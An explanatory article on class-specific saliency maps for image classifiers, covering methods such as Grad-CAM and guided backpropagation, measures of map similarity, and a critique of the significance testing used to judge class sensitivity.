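# Testing whether saliency maps differ between classes, and what class-specific explanations show about an image classifier

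## What is a class-specific saliency map?

A saliency map, sometimes called an attribution map, is an array of scores for how important each part of an input was to a classifier's output. For an image classifier, the parts are usually pixels, and software displays the scores as a heatmap over the image. A saliency method is a procedure for computing the map for a trained classifier.

Engineers use these maps to find out what a classifier has learned from its training data. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) trained a network to tell doctors from nurses, using 250 images of each from a search engine. The network did well on other images from the same search engine but reached only 82% at test time. Its saliency maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and it turned out that 78% of the doctors in the training images were men and 93% of the nurses were women. They added images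 of male nurses and female doctors, and the retrained network scored 90% on a more balanced test set.

A saliency map is meant to explain the network's score for one class, called the target class. The user picks the target class, which need not be the class the network predicted. A map is class-specific (many papers write "class-discriminative") if it marks evidence for its target class and not for the alternatives. If the maps for "nurse" and "doctor" are identical, neither can explain why the network preferred "nurse".

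### From pixels to probabilities

A colour photograph enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. In the standard convolutional network that Zeiler and Fergus (2013) describe in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, each layer slides a set of small learned filters across the grids it receives and records how strongly each filter responds at each position. A function called ReLU (rectified linear unit) replaces every negative response with zero. Some layers then keep only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which shrinks the grid.

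The grid of responses from one filter is called an activation map, or feature map. The first layer of Zeiler and Fergus's network applies 96 filters to a crop of 224 by 224 pixels and produces one 55 by 55 activation map per filter. Filters in the second layer respond to corners and to edges combined with colours, while some in the fourth respond to dog faces or birds' legs. Units in the last few layers are not arranged in a grid. Each connects to every unit in the layer below, and the final layer outputs one number per class.

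That number is the logit, the classifier's raw score for the class. It can be any size, positive or negative. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one. Writing $S_c$ for the logit of class $c$, the probability is

$$P_c = \frac{e^{S_c}}{\sum_{j} e^{S_j}}$$

Suppose a network with three classes gives "boxer" (the dog breed) a logit of 5, "tiger cat" 4 and "airliner" 1. Softmax turns these into probabilities of about 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01. Adding 2 to all three logits leaves the probabilities unchanged, because they depend only on the differences between logits.

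Most saliency maps explain the logit. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) used the logit rather than the probability to generate synthetic images representing a class, since a class's probability can rise just because other classes' scores fall. They also used the logit for their saliency maps. Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016) describe a weakness of the logit in *Not Just A Black Box*. Anything that contributes equally to all the logits cancels in the softmax and has no effect on the probabilities, but a map of one logit still marks it as important. If a patch of the photograph added 2 to all three logits above, the "boxer" map would highlight that patch, although it favours no class over any other. They propose subtracting, from each weight leading into the final layer, the average of that weight over all classes.

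### Six saliency methods

A saliency method takes a classifier, an image and a target class, and returns an array of scores. Li, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Quantitative Evaluations on Saliency Methods*, write the array as $E(I, f)_c$, where $I$ is the image, $f$ is the classifier and $c$ is the target class. In their definition, the array has the same height and width as the image.

Five of the six methods here work backwards from the class score, and the plain gradient is the simplest of them. Simonyan and colleagues approximate the logit near the given image with a linear function of the pixels. The function's weights are the gradient, and a large weight means that a small change to that pixel would change the logit a lot. Their map shows each pixel's largest absolute weight across the three colour channels.

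Gradient times input multiplies each pixel's gradient by its value. Shrikumar and colleagues describe the product as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the pixel were set to zero.

*Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation. Ordinary backpropagation computes the gradient by passing a signal from the output back through the layers. The guided version sets the signal to zero at any ReLU where either the forward value or the backward signal is negative, so only paths that increase the chosen output contribute. The resulting pictures are sharper, but Springenberg and colleagues point out that they no longer show a true gradient.

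Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the class score and distributes it back through the network to the pixels. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduces a version that divides each unit's share among the units that feed it, in proportion to what each one contributed, and keeps the total the same from layer to layer. Positive scores at the pixels count as evidence for the class and negative scores as evidence against it. Shrikumar and colleagues show that the basic LRP rule gives the same result as gradient times input when the network uses ReLUs and the calculation includes the bias terms (the constants that each unit adds to its input). In that case, agreement between the two methods doesn't independently confirm either one.

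Grad-CAM stops at the last convolutional layer, where the network still has a grid and the filters respond to fairly complex things. Let $A^k$ be the $k$-th activation map of that layer, $A^k_{ij}$ its value at position $(i,j)$, $Z$ the number of positions and $y^c$ the logit of the target class (the same quantity as $S_c$ above). The method first computes one weight per activation map, the average gradient of the logit over all positions:

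$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i \sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the activation maps with these weights and discards whatever is negative:

$$L^c_{\text{Grad-CAM}} = \text{ReLU}\left(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\right)$$

Suppose a layer has only two activation maps, one with a value of 1 at a dog's head and the other with a value of 1 at striped fur. If the weights for "boxer" are 0.8 and −0.3, the saliency map has a value of 0.8 at the dog's head and zero at the fur. If the weights for "tiger cat" are −0.2 and 0.9, it has a value of zero at the head and 0.9 at the fur. The activation maps are the same for both classes, so the saliency maps differ only because the weights do. Each saliency map is coarse, 14 by 14 in the VGG network that Selvaraju and colleagues used, and software enlarges it to the size of the photograph. Other methods also build their maps as weighted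 sums of activation maps, and together these methods make up the CAM family.

Occlusion needs no gradient. Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square across the image and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a Pomeranian's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" because the dog's ball was still in view. The network has to run again for every position of the square.

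### A dog and a cat

Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate class specificity with a photograph of a boxer dog and a tiger cat. When the target class is "tiger cat", Grad-CAM highlights the cat and not the dog. When the target is "boxer", it highlights the dog. Guided backpropagation produces nearly identical pictures for the two classes, both showing details of both animals. An edge detector, a simple filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, would also outline both animals. It uses neither a target class nor a trained network, so researchers have worried that some saliency maps resemble edge maps.

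The Grad-CAM paper also reports a test of whether people could tell the difference. For images with exactly two labelled categories, 43 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw maps made for each category and said which category each map depicted. They were right for 44.44% of the guided backpropagation maps and 61.23% of the Guided Grad-CAM maps, which multiply guided backpropagation by the enlarged Grad-CAM map. Guessing would give about 50%, so the Guided Grad-CAM maps helped, but not by much.

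The target class can also be one to which the network gives almost no probability. Selvaraju and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of the boxer and the cat so that the network gave "airliner" a probability above 0.9999 and "boxer" about 10⁻²⁰. Grad-CAM still located each animal when its class was the target. They present this as robustness, and it also means that a map can show where the support for a class lies without showing how much support there is. The usual display, as the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes it, further obscures the amount by rescaling each Grad-CAM map to run from 0 to 1.

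The dog and the cat are an easy case because the evidence for each is in a different place. Two breeds of terrier would be harder. If the picture contains only one dog, the evidence for both breeds may well be on the same head, and two overlapping maps could both be correct. Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025), in *CASE*, therefore expect maps for unrelated classes such as "airplane" and "barbell" to differ more than maps for "terrier" and "poodle". They also show an example where Grad-CAM, which highlights different regions for the dog and the cat, highlights nearly the same region for two different classes, so one photograph is not enough to establish whether a method is class-specific.

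### Same image or different images?

With many photographs there are two ways to compare classes, and they are easy to confuse.

In the same-image comparison, researchers compute a saliency map for each of two target classes on one photograph, measure how much the maps differ, and repeat this for other photographs. Williamson and colleagues use the two classes that the network ranks highest for each image. Only the target class changes, so if the saliency method has no random steps, any difference between the maps must come from that change.

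The group-average comparison takes a set of dog photographs and a set of cat photographs, averages the saliency maps within each set, and compares the two averages. Because the images differ as well as the class, the comparison can't show whether the maps are class-specific. Suppose the dogs mostly stand in the middle of the frame and the cats mostly lie along the bottom. An edge detector would produce two clearly different averages, although it uses no information about the classes or the network. Conversely, if both animals tend to sit in the centre, a perfectly class-specific method may give two averages with the same central blob.

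Group averages are useful when each position shows the same structure in every image, as in brain scans aligned to a common template. They can show where the maps for one group of scans tend to differ from the maps for another. But only the same-image comparison measures class sensitivity, which is how much a method's map changes when only the target class changes.

### Significance testing in plain words

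Saliency maps vary from photograph to photograph, so a difference between classes in a small sample may be due to chance. A significance test estimates how likely chance alone would be to produce a difference at least that large.

For each photograph, Williamson and colleagues measure the share of top-scoring pixels that its two maps have in common. Their null hypothesis, the statement they try to reject, is that the median share is at least 50%. Rejecting it supports the claim that the method tells the classes apart, at least by that standard.

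The p-value is the probability of getting data at least as far from the null hypothesis as the actual data, if the null hypothesis were true. For example, agreement might be below 50% for nine of ten photographs. If the true median were exactly 50%, each photograph would have an even chance of falling below it, like a coin toss, and the probability of nine or more doing so would be 11/1024, or about 0.011. Researchers in many fields reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is under 0.05, and call the result significant. If only six of the ten fell below 50%, the p-value would be about 0.38. That would not prove the null hypothesis, since ten photographs are too few to rule out much. A p-value of 0.011 also doesn't mean the null hypothesis has a 1.1% chance of being true, because the calculation assumes that it is true.

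Data are paired when each measurement in one set has a partner in the other. The two maps in a same-image comparison are paired because they come from one photograph, so anything unusual about it affects both. The dog and cat photographs in a group-average comparison are not paired. Pairing also helps when researchers compare two saliency methods on the same images, because a picture that is hard for both methods does not count against either. A test for paired data makes no sense on two unrelated sets of photographs.

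Effect size is how big the difference is, not how sure we can be that it exists. If 5,200 of 10,000 photographs fall below 50% agreement, the same coin-toss calculation gives a p-value of about 0.00003. Yet the median agreement might be 49%, meaning the two maps still share almost half of their top pixels in a typical photograph. A p-value shrinks as the sample grows, even when the effect stays small, so a reader needs the agreement figure as well as the test result.

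## How is the difference between two classes' maps measured and tested?

A saliency map of a 224 by 224 pixel photograph holds 50,176 scores. To test whether two target classes get different maps, researchers must first reduce each pair of maps to a single number, which can vary greatly depending on the measure they use. The main measures are Pearson correlation, structural similarity and top-k agreement.

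### Three measures of similarity

Different measures can disagree widely about the same two maps, as a made-up example shows. The first map scores every pixel 1 inside a 50 by 50 pixel square near the top left corner of the photograph, and 0 elsewhere. The second map does the same for a square near the bottom right. The squares don't overlap, and each covers about 5% of the photograph.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two sets of scores rise and fall together. If $E_i$ and $E'_i$ are the scores of pixel $i$ in the two maps, and $\bar{E}$ and $\bar{E}'$ are the average scores, the correlation is

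$$r = \frac{\sum_i (E_i-\bar{E})(E'_i-\bar{E}')}{\sqrt{\sum_i (E_i-\bar{E})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (E'_i-\bar{E}')^2}}$$

The correlation $r$ is 1 if one map is a rescaled copy of the other and −1 if one is a rescaled negative of the other. For the two squares it is about −0.05. It is this close to zero, even though the maps highlight completely different places, because they agree about the 90% of the picture that both leave blank. For maps made only of ones and zeros, $r$ reaches −1 only if each map highlights exactly what the other leaves blank. Two small highlights in different places therefore normally produce a correlation near zero.

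Pearson correlation doesn't measure the amount of evidence. If the support for "tiger cat" had the same shape as the support for "boxer" but was a hundred times weaker, $r$ would still be 1. It also doesn't account for distance, because it compares each pixel only with the same pixel in the other map, so a thin outline shifted by two pixels can look unrelated to the original. If one of the maps is blank, $r$ is undefined because the formula divides by zero. This can happen with Grad-CAM, which discards negative values and may leave nothing for a class with no support. Spearman correlation is a variant that replaces each score with its rank before applying the formula, so a few extreme pixels can't dominate the result.

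Structural similarity, or SSIM, compares the maps one small window at a time. For a window $x$ in one map and the matching window $y$ in the other, it is

$$\text{SSIM}(x,y) = \frac{(2\mu_x\mu_y + C_1)(2\sigma_{xy} + C_2)}{(\mu_x^2+\mu_y^2+C_1)(\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2+C_2)}$$

where $\mu$ is the average score in the window, $\sigma^2$ is the variance, $\sigma_{xy}$ is the covariance between the two windows, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares the overall level of the scores and the second compares their pattern. The SSIM of the whole pair is the average over all windows, and identical maps score 1.

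The two squares get an SSIM of nearly 0.9 because most windows are blank in both maps. In those windows, only the constants in the formula remain, and the result is exactly 1. SSIM doesn't measure whether the matching windows contain anything important, so two sparse maps can get a high score even when their highlights are in opposite corners. The score also depends on how the software has rescaled the maps' values. Researchers often use SSIM to compare maps from different networks. *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (2020), for example, used it to test whether maps from trained networks differ from maps from random ones, and to measure how repeatable the maps are.

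Top-k agreement looks only at the highest scores. The researcher picks a number $k$, finds the $k$ highest-scoring pixels in each map, and calculates the share that the two sets have in common:

$$F(E,E',k) = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(E)\cap \text{top}_k(E')\,|}{k}$$

The agreement between the two made-up maps is 0% when $k$ is the number of pixels in one square. If the second square were 25 pixels to the right of the first, the squares would overlap by half and the agreement would be 50%. Two random sets of pixels, each covering 5% of the picture, would share about 5% of their pixels on average.

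This measure avoids the problem of blank backgrounds, but it ignores every pixel outside the top $k$, as well as the size and order of the scores within the top $k$. Suppose both maps peak on a dog's head, with a score of 0.8 for "boxer" and 0.01 for "tiger cat". Their top pixels could be identical, even though the second map shows hardly any support for "tiger cat". The result also depends on $k$. As $k$ grows towards the number of pixels in the photograph, agreement approaches 100%, whatever the maps look like.

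### The most and least likely classes

The first systematic comparisons used the classes that a network ranked most and least likely for each image. In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) took one photograph from each of the 1,000 classes in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. For each photograph, they computed a map for each of the two classes using VGG16, a standard convolutional network. In one example, the most likely class is "Cardigan Welsh corgi" and the least likely is "black widow spider". They calculated the Spearman correlation between the two maps, and repeated this for maps computed at several layers of the network.

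They reasoned that the map for the least likely class should be uninformative, because the object isn't in the picture, and so the correlation should be close to zero. It was close to 1 at every layer for both guided backpropagation and excitation backpropagation, which passes a signal back from the class score through positive weights only. Contrastive excitation backpropagation, which subtracts a second map made for a virtual "not this class" output, came closest to zero.

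Several methods had negative correlations, including Grad-CAM and a version of the plain gradient that sums the three colour channels. Rebuffi and colleagues attribute this to the summing, which lets positive and negative contributions offset each other. If the gradients at one pixel are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for "corgi" and −0.3, −0.2 and −0.1 for "black widow spider", the sums are 0.6 and −0.6. The older method, which keeps the largest absolute value, gives 0.3 for both. A pixel that counts for the dog and against the spider then looks equally important in both maps, so part of the similarity between two gradient maps can come from the way the software combines the colour channels.

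Rebuffi and colleagues also introduced a technique, meta-saliency, that weakens the correlation for nearly all the methods they tried. It takes one small training step towards the target class, then computes the map on the slightly altered network. In their examples, the map for the least likely class then looks more random. However, the map now describes a slightly different network from the one that made the prediction.

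Also in 2020, Li and colleagues applied the same kind of comparison to seven saliency methods, using Pearson correlation. They used two networks, VGG16 and ResNet50, and two collections of everyday scenes, COCO and PASCAL VOC. These are the averages over the four combinations:

| Method | Correlation between most and least likely class |
| --- | --- |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.990 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.516 |
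| Plain gradient | 0.461 |
| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 0.226 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.013 |
| Occlusion | −0.099 |
| RISE | −0.239 |

Integrated gradients adds up the gradient along a path from a reference image, such as a plain grey one, to the photograph. RISE covers the photograph with many random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the class score high. RISE and occlusion are both perturbation methods, which change the input and measure how the output changes.

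For a photograph whose most likely class was "cat" and least likely class was "bed", the two guided backpropagation maps were almost identical. The perturbation methods highlighted complementary regions for the two classes, which fits their negative averages. If covering the cat lowers the score for "cat" and raises the score for "bed", the same patch gets a positive value in one map and a negative value in the other.

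Guided backpropagation ranked last in both studies, which used different networks, photographs and types of correlation, so that result looks solid. The order of the better methods is less certain. Contrastive excitation backpropagation had the correlation closest to zero for Rebuffi and colleagues but averaged 0.226 for Li and colleagues, well behind Grad-CAM. Rebuffi and colleagues want the correlation to be as near zero as possible, whereas Li and colleagues also count negative values as good. If a dog's face is evidence against "spider", a signed map should show that, and a negative correlation would be correct.

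A low correlation between two classes' maps doesn't prove that a method is good, because a method that produced fresh random noise for every class would also score about zero. Li and colleagues treat low correlation only as a necessary condition.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2021), in *Mutual Information Preserving Back-propagation*, measured the distance between maps instead of their similarity. They picked two ImageNet classes at random and used the network VGG19 to compute maps for both classes on each of 1,000 photographs. The two classes were the same for every photograph, so most of the photographs probably contained neither. For each pair of maps they calculated the L2 distance, which is the square root of the sum of squared differences between matching pixels. The maps from guided backpropagation again differed little between classes, while those from the plain gradient and LRP differed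 much more.

Deng and colleagues' results for deep Taylor decomposition show how an average can mislead. The method's average distance was larger than that of guided backpropagation, which would normally suggest that it responds to the class. But for individual photographs, the two classes' maps were often practically the same, with a distance of zero. In the other cases, one class had a negative logit and a map that was zero everywhere, which made the distance large. Deng and colleagues concluded that the method is not class-sensitive.

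These studies compare averages without testing a hypothesis about them. They also set an easy task, since a corgi and a black widow spider have little in common. A user is more likely to wonder why the network chose one breed of dog over another.

### A test for the two most likely classes

Williamson and colleagues compare the network's top two predicted classes. Their examples include "green lizard" with "American chameleon" and "valley" with "cliff".

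For each network, they draw 1,000 validation images at random and keep those the network classifies correctly. They compute one map for the top class and another for the runner-up, and mark the highest-scoring 5% of pixels in each. On a 224 by 224 photograph, that would be about 2,500 pixels, the same area as one of the made-up squares. The top-k agreement between the two sets gives one score per photograph.

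The CAM family produces coarse maps. In the ResNet50 that Li and colleagues used, the last convolutional layer is a 7 by 7 grid, so the top 5% of a map covers the area of only about two and a half grid positions. At that resolution, the agreement score mostly reflects whether the two maps peak in the same place.

In symbols, their null hypothesis and its alternative are:

$$H_0: \text{Median}(F) \ge 0.50 \qquad H_1: \text{Median}(F) < 0.50$$

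Williamson and colleagues describe the threshold as lenient. They test the hypothesis with the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which works with ranks and doesn't require the scores to follow a bell curve. For the same reason, *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) uses it to check whether saliency methods score better than a random map on the same image. That comparison uses two scores from each image, while the class-sensitivity test compares each image's single score with a fixed 50%.

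Suppose eight photographs have the agreement scores below. We first subtract 50% from each score, then rank the differences by size, ignoring the sign, so that the smallest gets rank 1.

| Photograph | Agreement | Difference from 50% | Rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 12% | −38 | 8 |
| B | 20% | −30 | 7 |
| C | 27% | −23 | 6 |
| D | 31% | −19 | 5 |
| E | 36% | −14 | 4 |
| F | 62% | +12 | 3 |
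| G | 44% | −6 | 2 |
| H | 55% | +5 | 1 |

The third step is to add up the ranks of the photographs that scored above 50%. Only F and H scored above 50%, so the sum is 3 + 1 = 4. The ranks of the other six add up to 32. If the scores were spread symmetrically around 50%, each rank would be equally likely to belong to a photograph above or below 50%, and the two sums would tend to be similar.

With eight photographs there are $2^8 = 256$ ways to assign the signs, all equally likely under that assumption. The positive ranks sum to 4 or less in only seven of them: when there are no positive ranks, when the only one is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and when they are 1 and 2 or 1 and 3. The p-value is therefore 7/256, or about 0.027, which is below 0.05, so the test rejects the null hypothesis. The median of the eight scores is 33.5%.

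Counting the photographs on each side of 50%, as in a coin-toss calculation, would give a p-value of 37/256, or about 0.14. The Wilcoxon test gives a smaller value because it also uses the sizes of the differences, and the two photographs above 50% are only slightly above it. Unlike the count, the Wilcoxon test assumes that the differences are distributed symmetrically.

The test is one-sided, so only low agreement counts against the null hypothesis. If every score in the table were mirrored around 50%, so that 12% became 88% and so on, the sum of the positive ranks would be 32 and the p-value would be 251/256, or about 0.98. With hundreds of photographs, a similar pattern would give a p-value that rounds to 1. A p-value of 1 in this test therefore means that the scores lie mostly above 50% and that a test in the opposite direction would have been significant.

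As in the coin-toss example, a small difference can be significant in a large sample. With 800 photographs, the p-value is under 0.05 if the positive ranks make up less than about 46.6% of the total, compared with 50% for an even split. It is under 0.0001 if they make up less than about 42.4%.

### Results on four networks

Williamson and colleagues compared their method, CASE, with five existing members of the CAM family. CASE takes the target class's gradient and removes the part it shares with commonly confused classes. The five existing methods differ in how they weight the activation maps. Grad-CAM averages the gradients, Grad-CAM++ changes how that average is taken, and LayerCAM gives each position its own weight. AblationCAM switches off one map at a time and records how far the class score falls, while ScoreCAM uses each map as a mask over the photograph and records the resulting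 score.

All four networks had learned to classify ImageNet photographs. The p-values were:

| Method | ConvNeXt | DenseNet | ResNet | VGG |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AblationCAM | 1 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.8734 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.0179 | < 0.0001 | 1 | < 0.0001 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 | 1 |
| ScoreCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

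CASE passed on all four networks. The five baselines passed in 10 of their 20 combinations with the networks, and none passed on all four. All five passed on DenseNet, but they passed in only 5 of 15 combinations on the other three networks. ScoreCAM was the only baseline that passed on ResNet.

Williamson and colleagues conclude that many popular methods give nearly identical maps whatever the class. The p-values in the table support a weaker claim, because a method whose maps typically share 55% of their top pixels would fail the test just as one with identical maps would. Histograms in the paper's appendix show that on ResNet many of the agreement scores centre near or above 50%, which is substantial overlap but not necessarily near-identity. A table of median agreements would have shown how similar the maps typically are. *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* reports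 a comparable figure, the median difference from the random baseline, whenever a result is significant.

The table also makes it hard to call a method class-sensitive or class-insensitive in general. Grad-CAM++ passes on VGG and fails on ResNet, while ScoreCAM does the reverse. Grad-CAM on ConvNeXt is borderline. Its p-value of 0.8734 is no evidence that the median is below 50%, but a test in the other direction wouldn't have been significant either.

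Grad-CAM's failures on ResNet and VGG can be consistent with the near-zero correlation that Li and colleagues found on networks of the same two families, because the two studies compared different pairs of classes. Li and colleagues compared the most likely class with the least likely, while Williamson and colleagues compared the most likely with the second most likely. Grad-CAM can produce different maps for "cat" and "bed" and still highlight the same head for two kinds of lizard. The measures also differ, since correlation uses the whole map and top-k agreement uses only its peak.

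The paper describes its evaluation as covering four architectures and two datasets, but the p-values in the main table are for ImageNet only. The second dataset, CIFAR-100, is used in a check on DenseNet. All four networks are convolutional, so the results don't show how the methods behave on vision transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches. Williamson and colleagues note that they tested only images with a single correct label and don't know how CASE would perform on images with several labels or in models that combine vision and language.

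### Changing the training run and the layer

Every method passed on DenseNet, so Williamson and colleagues checked whether this was due to chance in a single training run. They trained DenseNet-201 five times on CIFAR-100, a set of 32 by 32 pixel images in 100 classes, each time with a different random seed, which changes the starting weights and other random choices in training. All six methods passed on all five networks, and the ranking of the methods by average agreement stayed consistent. They take this as evidence that DenseNet's class-distinct maps are a stable property of the architecture. They didn't repeat the check for the other three networks, so it's unclear how much the failures there depend on the training run.

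A second check casts doubt on the role of the architecture. The maps in the main table come from DenseNet's final convolutional layer. Williamson and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with the same network, weights and procedure, but took the maps from norm5, a normalisation layer shortly after the final convolutional layer that rescales the activations before they reach the classifier.

| Method | Final convolution | norm5 |
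| --- | --- | --- |
| AblationCAM | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| Grad-CAM++ | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| LayerCAM | < 0.0001 | 1 |
| ScoreCAM | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |
| CASE | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 |

Four of the five baselines went from a clear pass to a p-value of 1. If the main table had used norm5 for DenseNet, the baselines would have passed in 6 of 20 combinations instead of 10.

The direction of the change is surprising because one might expect a layer even closer to the classifier to do at least as well. Rebuffi and colleagues found that a network's features become more class-sensitive towards the output, and that Grad-CAM produced meaningful maps only at the last convolutional layer of VGG16.

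Williamson and colleagues attribute the result to sparsity. They counted a channel (activation map) as active if its average value exceeded 0.001. Fewer than 20 channels were active for a typical class at the final convolution, compared with about 1,050 at norm5 and several hundred in the layers they used for the other networks. They suggest that the few active channels at the final convolution are specific to particular classes, and that norm5 blends them with channels that many classes share.

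The design of DenseNet-201 may explain part of the difference more simply. Each convolution of this kind adds only 32 channels to those from earlier layers, and norm5 receives the full stack of 1,920. Fewer than 20 active channels out of 32 at the final convolution is not especially sparse, and 1,050 out of 1,920 at norm5 is only a little over half. A map made at the final convolution also leaves out the other 1,888 channels that reach the classifier. If most of the evidence that two classes share is in those channels, the maps could differ because they omit it. Testing this would require checking whether maps from other small groups of channels in the same stack also differ between classes.

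## What does the significance test assume, and where can it mislead?

If a saliency method has no random steps, comparing pixel scores is enough to tell whether one network's maps for two classes differ on a single photograph. Repeating the calculation gives the same two maps, so there is no random variation for a significance test to account for.

Williamson and colleagues drew their photographs at random from the ImageNet validation set, and another draw would have given somewhat different agreement scores. The p-value accounts only for this chance variation. So before researchers can test the claim "this method gives different maps for different classes", they have to specify a population of photographs and how big a difference counts.

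In the CASE paper, the population is the validation photographs that the network classifies correctly. This excludes the network's mistakes, where a user would most like to know why it preferred one class to another. Each network also has its own set of correctly classified photographs and its own runner-up class for each. A pass on DenseNet and a failure on ResNet therefore involve partly different photographs and class pairs, as well as different networks.

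For methods with random steps, we also need to measure how well maps for the same class agree between runs. RISE draws random masks, so its map for "boxer" changes a little from one run to the next. If two runs for the same class share 70% of their top pixels, we can learn almost nothing about the classes from an agreement of 68% between two of them.

### The 50% threshold

The threshold sets how much two maps must differ to count as different. Top-k agreement is 100% for identical maps and about 5% for unrelated sets of top pixels. The 50% threshold lies between these values, and no theory determines where it should be.

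Two methods that behave similarly can have p-values at opposite extremes. A method with a median agreement of 45% passes the test if the sample is large enough, while one with a median of 55% fails. Yet the first method's maps share nine times as many top pixels as unrelated sets would, and nearly half of the second method's top pixels change with the class.

Even 5% is too low a baseline for most photographs, because both maps tend to fall on the object. If the object fills a fifth of the picture and each set of top pixels lands at random within it, the expected agreement is 25%, and if the object fills a tenth, it is 50%. The same score can therefore occur when the maps highlight unrelated positions on a small object or when both strongly favor the same part of a large one.

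There is also no lower limit, so random noise would get the smallest p-values of all.

The threshold also interacts with the number of pixels compared. Williamson and colleagues varied this for CASE, marking the top 5%, 10% and 15% of pixels, and the agreement between the two classes rose each time on all four networks. For randomly placed areas, the average agreement would rise from 5% to 15%. But if the threshold stays at 50%, the same maps could pass at one setting and fail at another. A simple remedy is to rescale the agreement $F$ so that random placement scores 0 and identical maps score 1:

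$$F_{\text{adj}} = \frac{F - m}{1 - m}$$

where $m$ is the share of the photograph that each set covers. An agreement of 45% becomes 0.42 when $m$ is 5% and 0.35 when $m$ is 15%.

### Skewed scores

Williamson and colleagues state their hypothesis in terms of the median, but the Wilcoxon signed-rank test tests the median only if the scores are symmetric. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, describes its version as a test of whether the differences are symmetric about zero. Scores can be asymmetric about 50% even when their median is above it, and the test may then reject a true null hypothesis.

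If 60 of 100 photographs have an agreement of 55% and the other 40 have an agreement of 5%, the median is 55%. If the whole population has the same mix, the null hypothesis that the median is at least 50% is true.

The 60 higher scores are 5 points above the 50% threshold, and the 40 lower ones are 45 points below it. The smaller differences are tied for ranks 1 to 60, so each gets the average rank, 30.5. The larger ones are tied for ranks 61 to 100, so each gets 80.5. The positive ranks add up to 60 × 30.5 = 1,830 and the negative ranks to 40 × 80.5 = 3,220. If the scores were symmetric about 50%, each sum would average 2,525, with a standard deviation of about 281. The positive sum is about 2.5 standard deviations below that average, which gives a p-value of about 0.007. The test rejects the hypothesis, and a reader would conclude that the median is below 50%.

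The simple coin-toss count, called the sign test, gives a p-value of 0.98 here, which is the right verdict on the median.

The signed-rank test concerns the pseudomedian rather than the median. The pseudomedian is calculated by averaging the scores of every possible pair of photographs and taking the median of those averages. In the example, each pair averages 55%, 30% or 5%, and the pseudomedian is 30%. The median and pseudomedian are equal when the scores are symmetric, but if the scores are skewed, a significant result can be correct about the pseudomedian and wrong about the median.

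The error can also go the other way. If agreement is 45% in 60 photographs and 95% in the other 40, the median is below the threshold, but the signed-rank test gives a p-value of 0.99, while the sign test gives 0.03. A method can therefore separate the classes by this standard in most photographs and still fail the signed-rank test because its maps are nearly identical in the rest.

The sign test is usually criticized for needing more data, which matters with eight photographs but hardly at all with 800, where the result is significant once 424 of them are below 50%. Neither test has a natural way to handle a photograph at exactly 50%, and SciPy discards such cases by default. They should be rare with about 2,500 pixels in each set.

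### Coarse grids

Scores from the CAM family are likely to be skewed. On a 7 by 7 grid, each position covers 32 by 32 pixels of the photograph. Software enlarges the grid by interpolating between positions, so the enlarged map always peaks at the centre of a grid position.

If each map has a single round highlight, the top 5% of pixels form a disc with a radius of about 28 pixels. The discs coincide when both maps peak at the same position, and agreement is close to 100%. If the peaks are one position apart, the centres are 32 pixels apart and the discs share only about 32% of their area. Real highlights are less regular, but the scores will still tend to cluster at high and low values.

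Moving the peak by one position is therefore enough to take a photograph below the threshold. On a close-up of a dog, that could be the distance from an ear to an eye. The peak can move this far even when the two maps are almost the same, for example when two neighbouring positions score 0.80 and 0.79 for one class and 0.79 and 0.80 for the other. Such a small difference would hardly affect the correlation over the whole grid.

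The number of grid positions also varies between networks. The top 5% covers about ten positions on the 14 by 14 grid that Selvaraju and colleagues used with VGG, but only about two and a half on a 7 by 7 grid. An agreement score from the larger grid therefore depends on more positions, even though both scores use the same percentage of pixels.

### Blank maps

In the CASE paper, ScoreCAM passes the test on three of the four networks, with a p-value below 0.0001 each time. Yet Williamson and colleagues write in the caption to a figure of example maps that methods like ScoreCAM often produce "visually identical or absent explanations". The caption describes only a handful of examples, and ScoreCAM's maps may well differ between classes in most other photographs. But the missing maps could also produce the low agreement between classes, so the result is hard to explain without knowing how the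 software treats blank maps.

A blank map has no top 5%, because every pixel has the same score. The result then depends on how the program breaks the tie:

| What the program does with a blank map | Agreement with a normal map |
| --- | --- |
| Takes pixels in storage order, starting at the top of the picture | Usually 0% |
| Picks pixels at random | About 5% |
| Takes every pixel that reaches the cut-off score, which is zero | 100% |
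| Leaves the photograph out | No score |

The first two rules treat a missing explanation as strong evidence that the method distinguishes the classes, while the third treats it as evidence that the method doesn't. Leaving the photograph out avoids both errors, but then the test covers only photographs where both classes have a map. The CASE paper doesn't say which rule it used.

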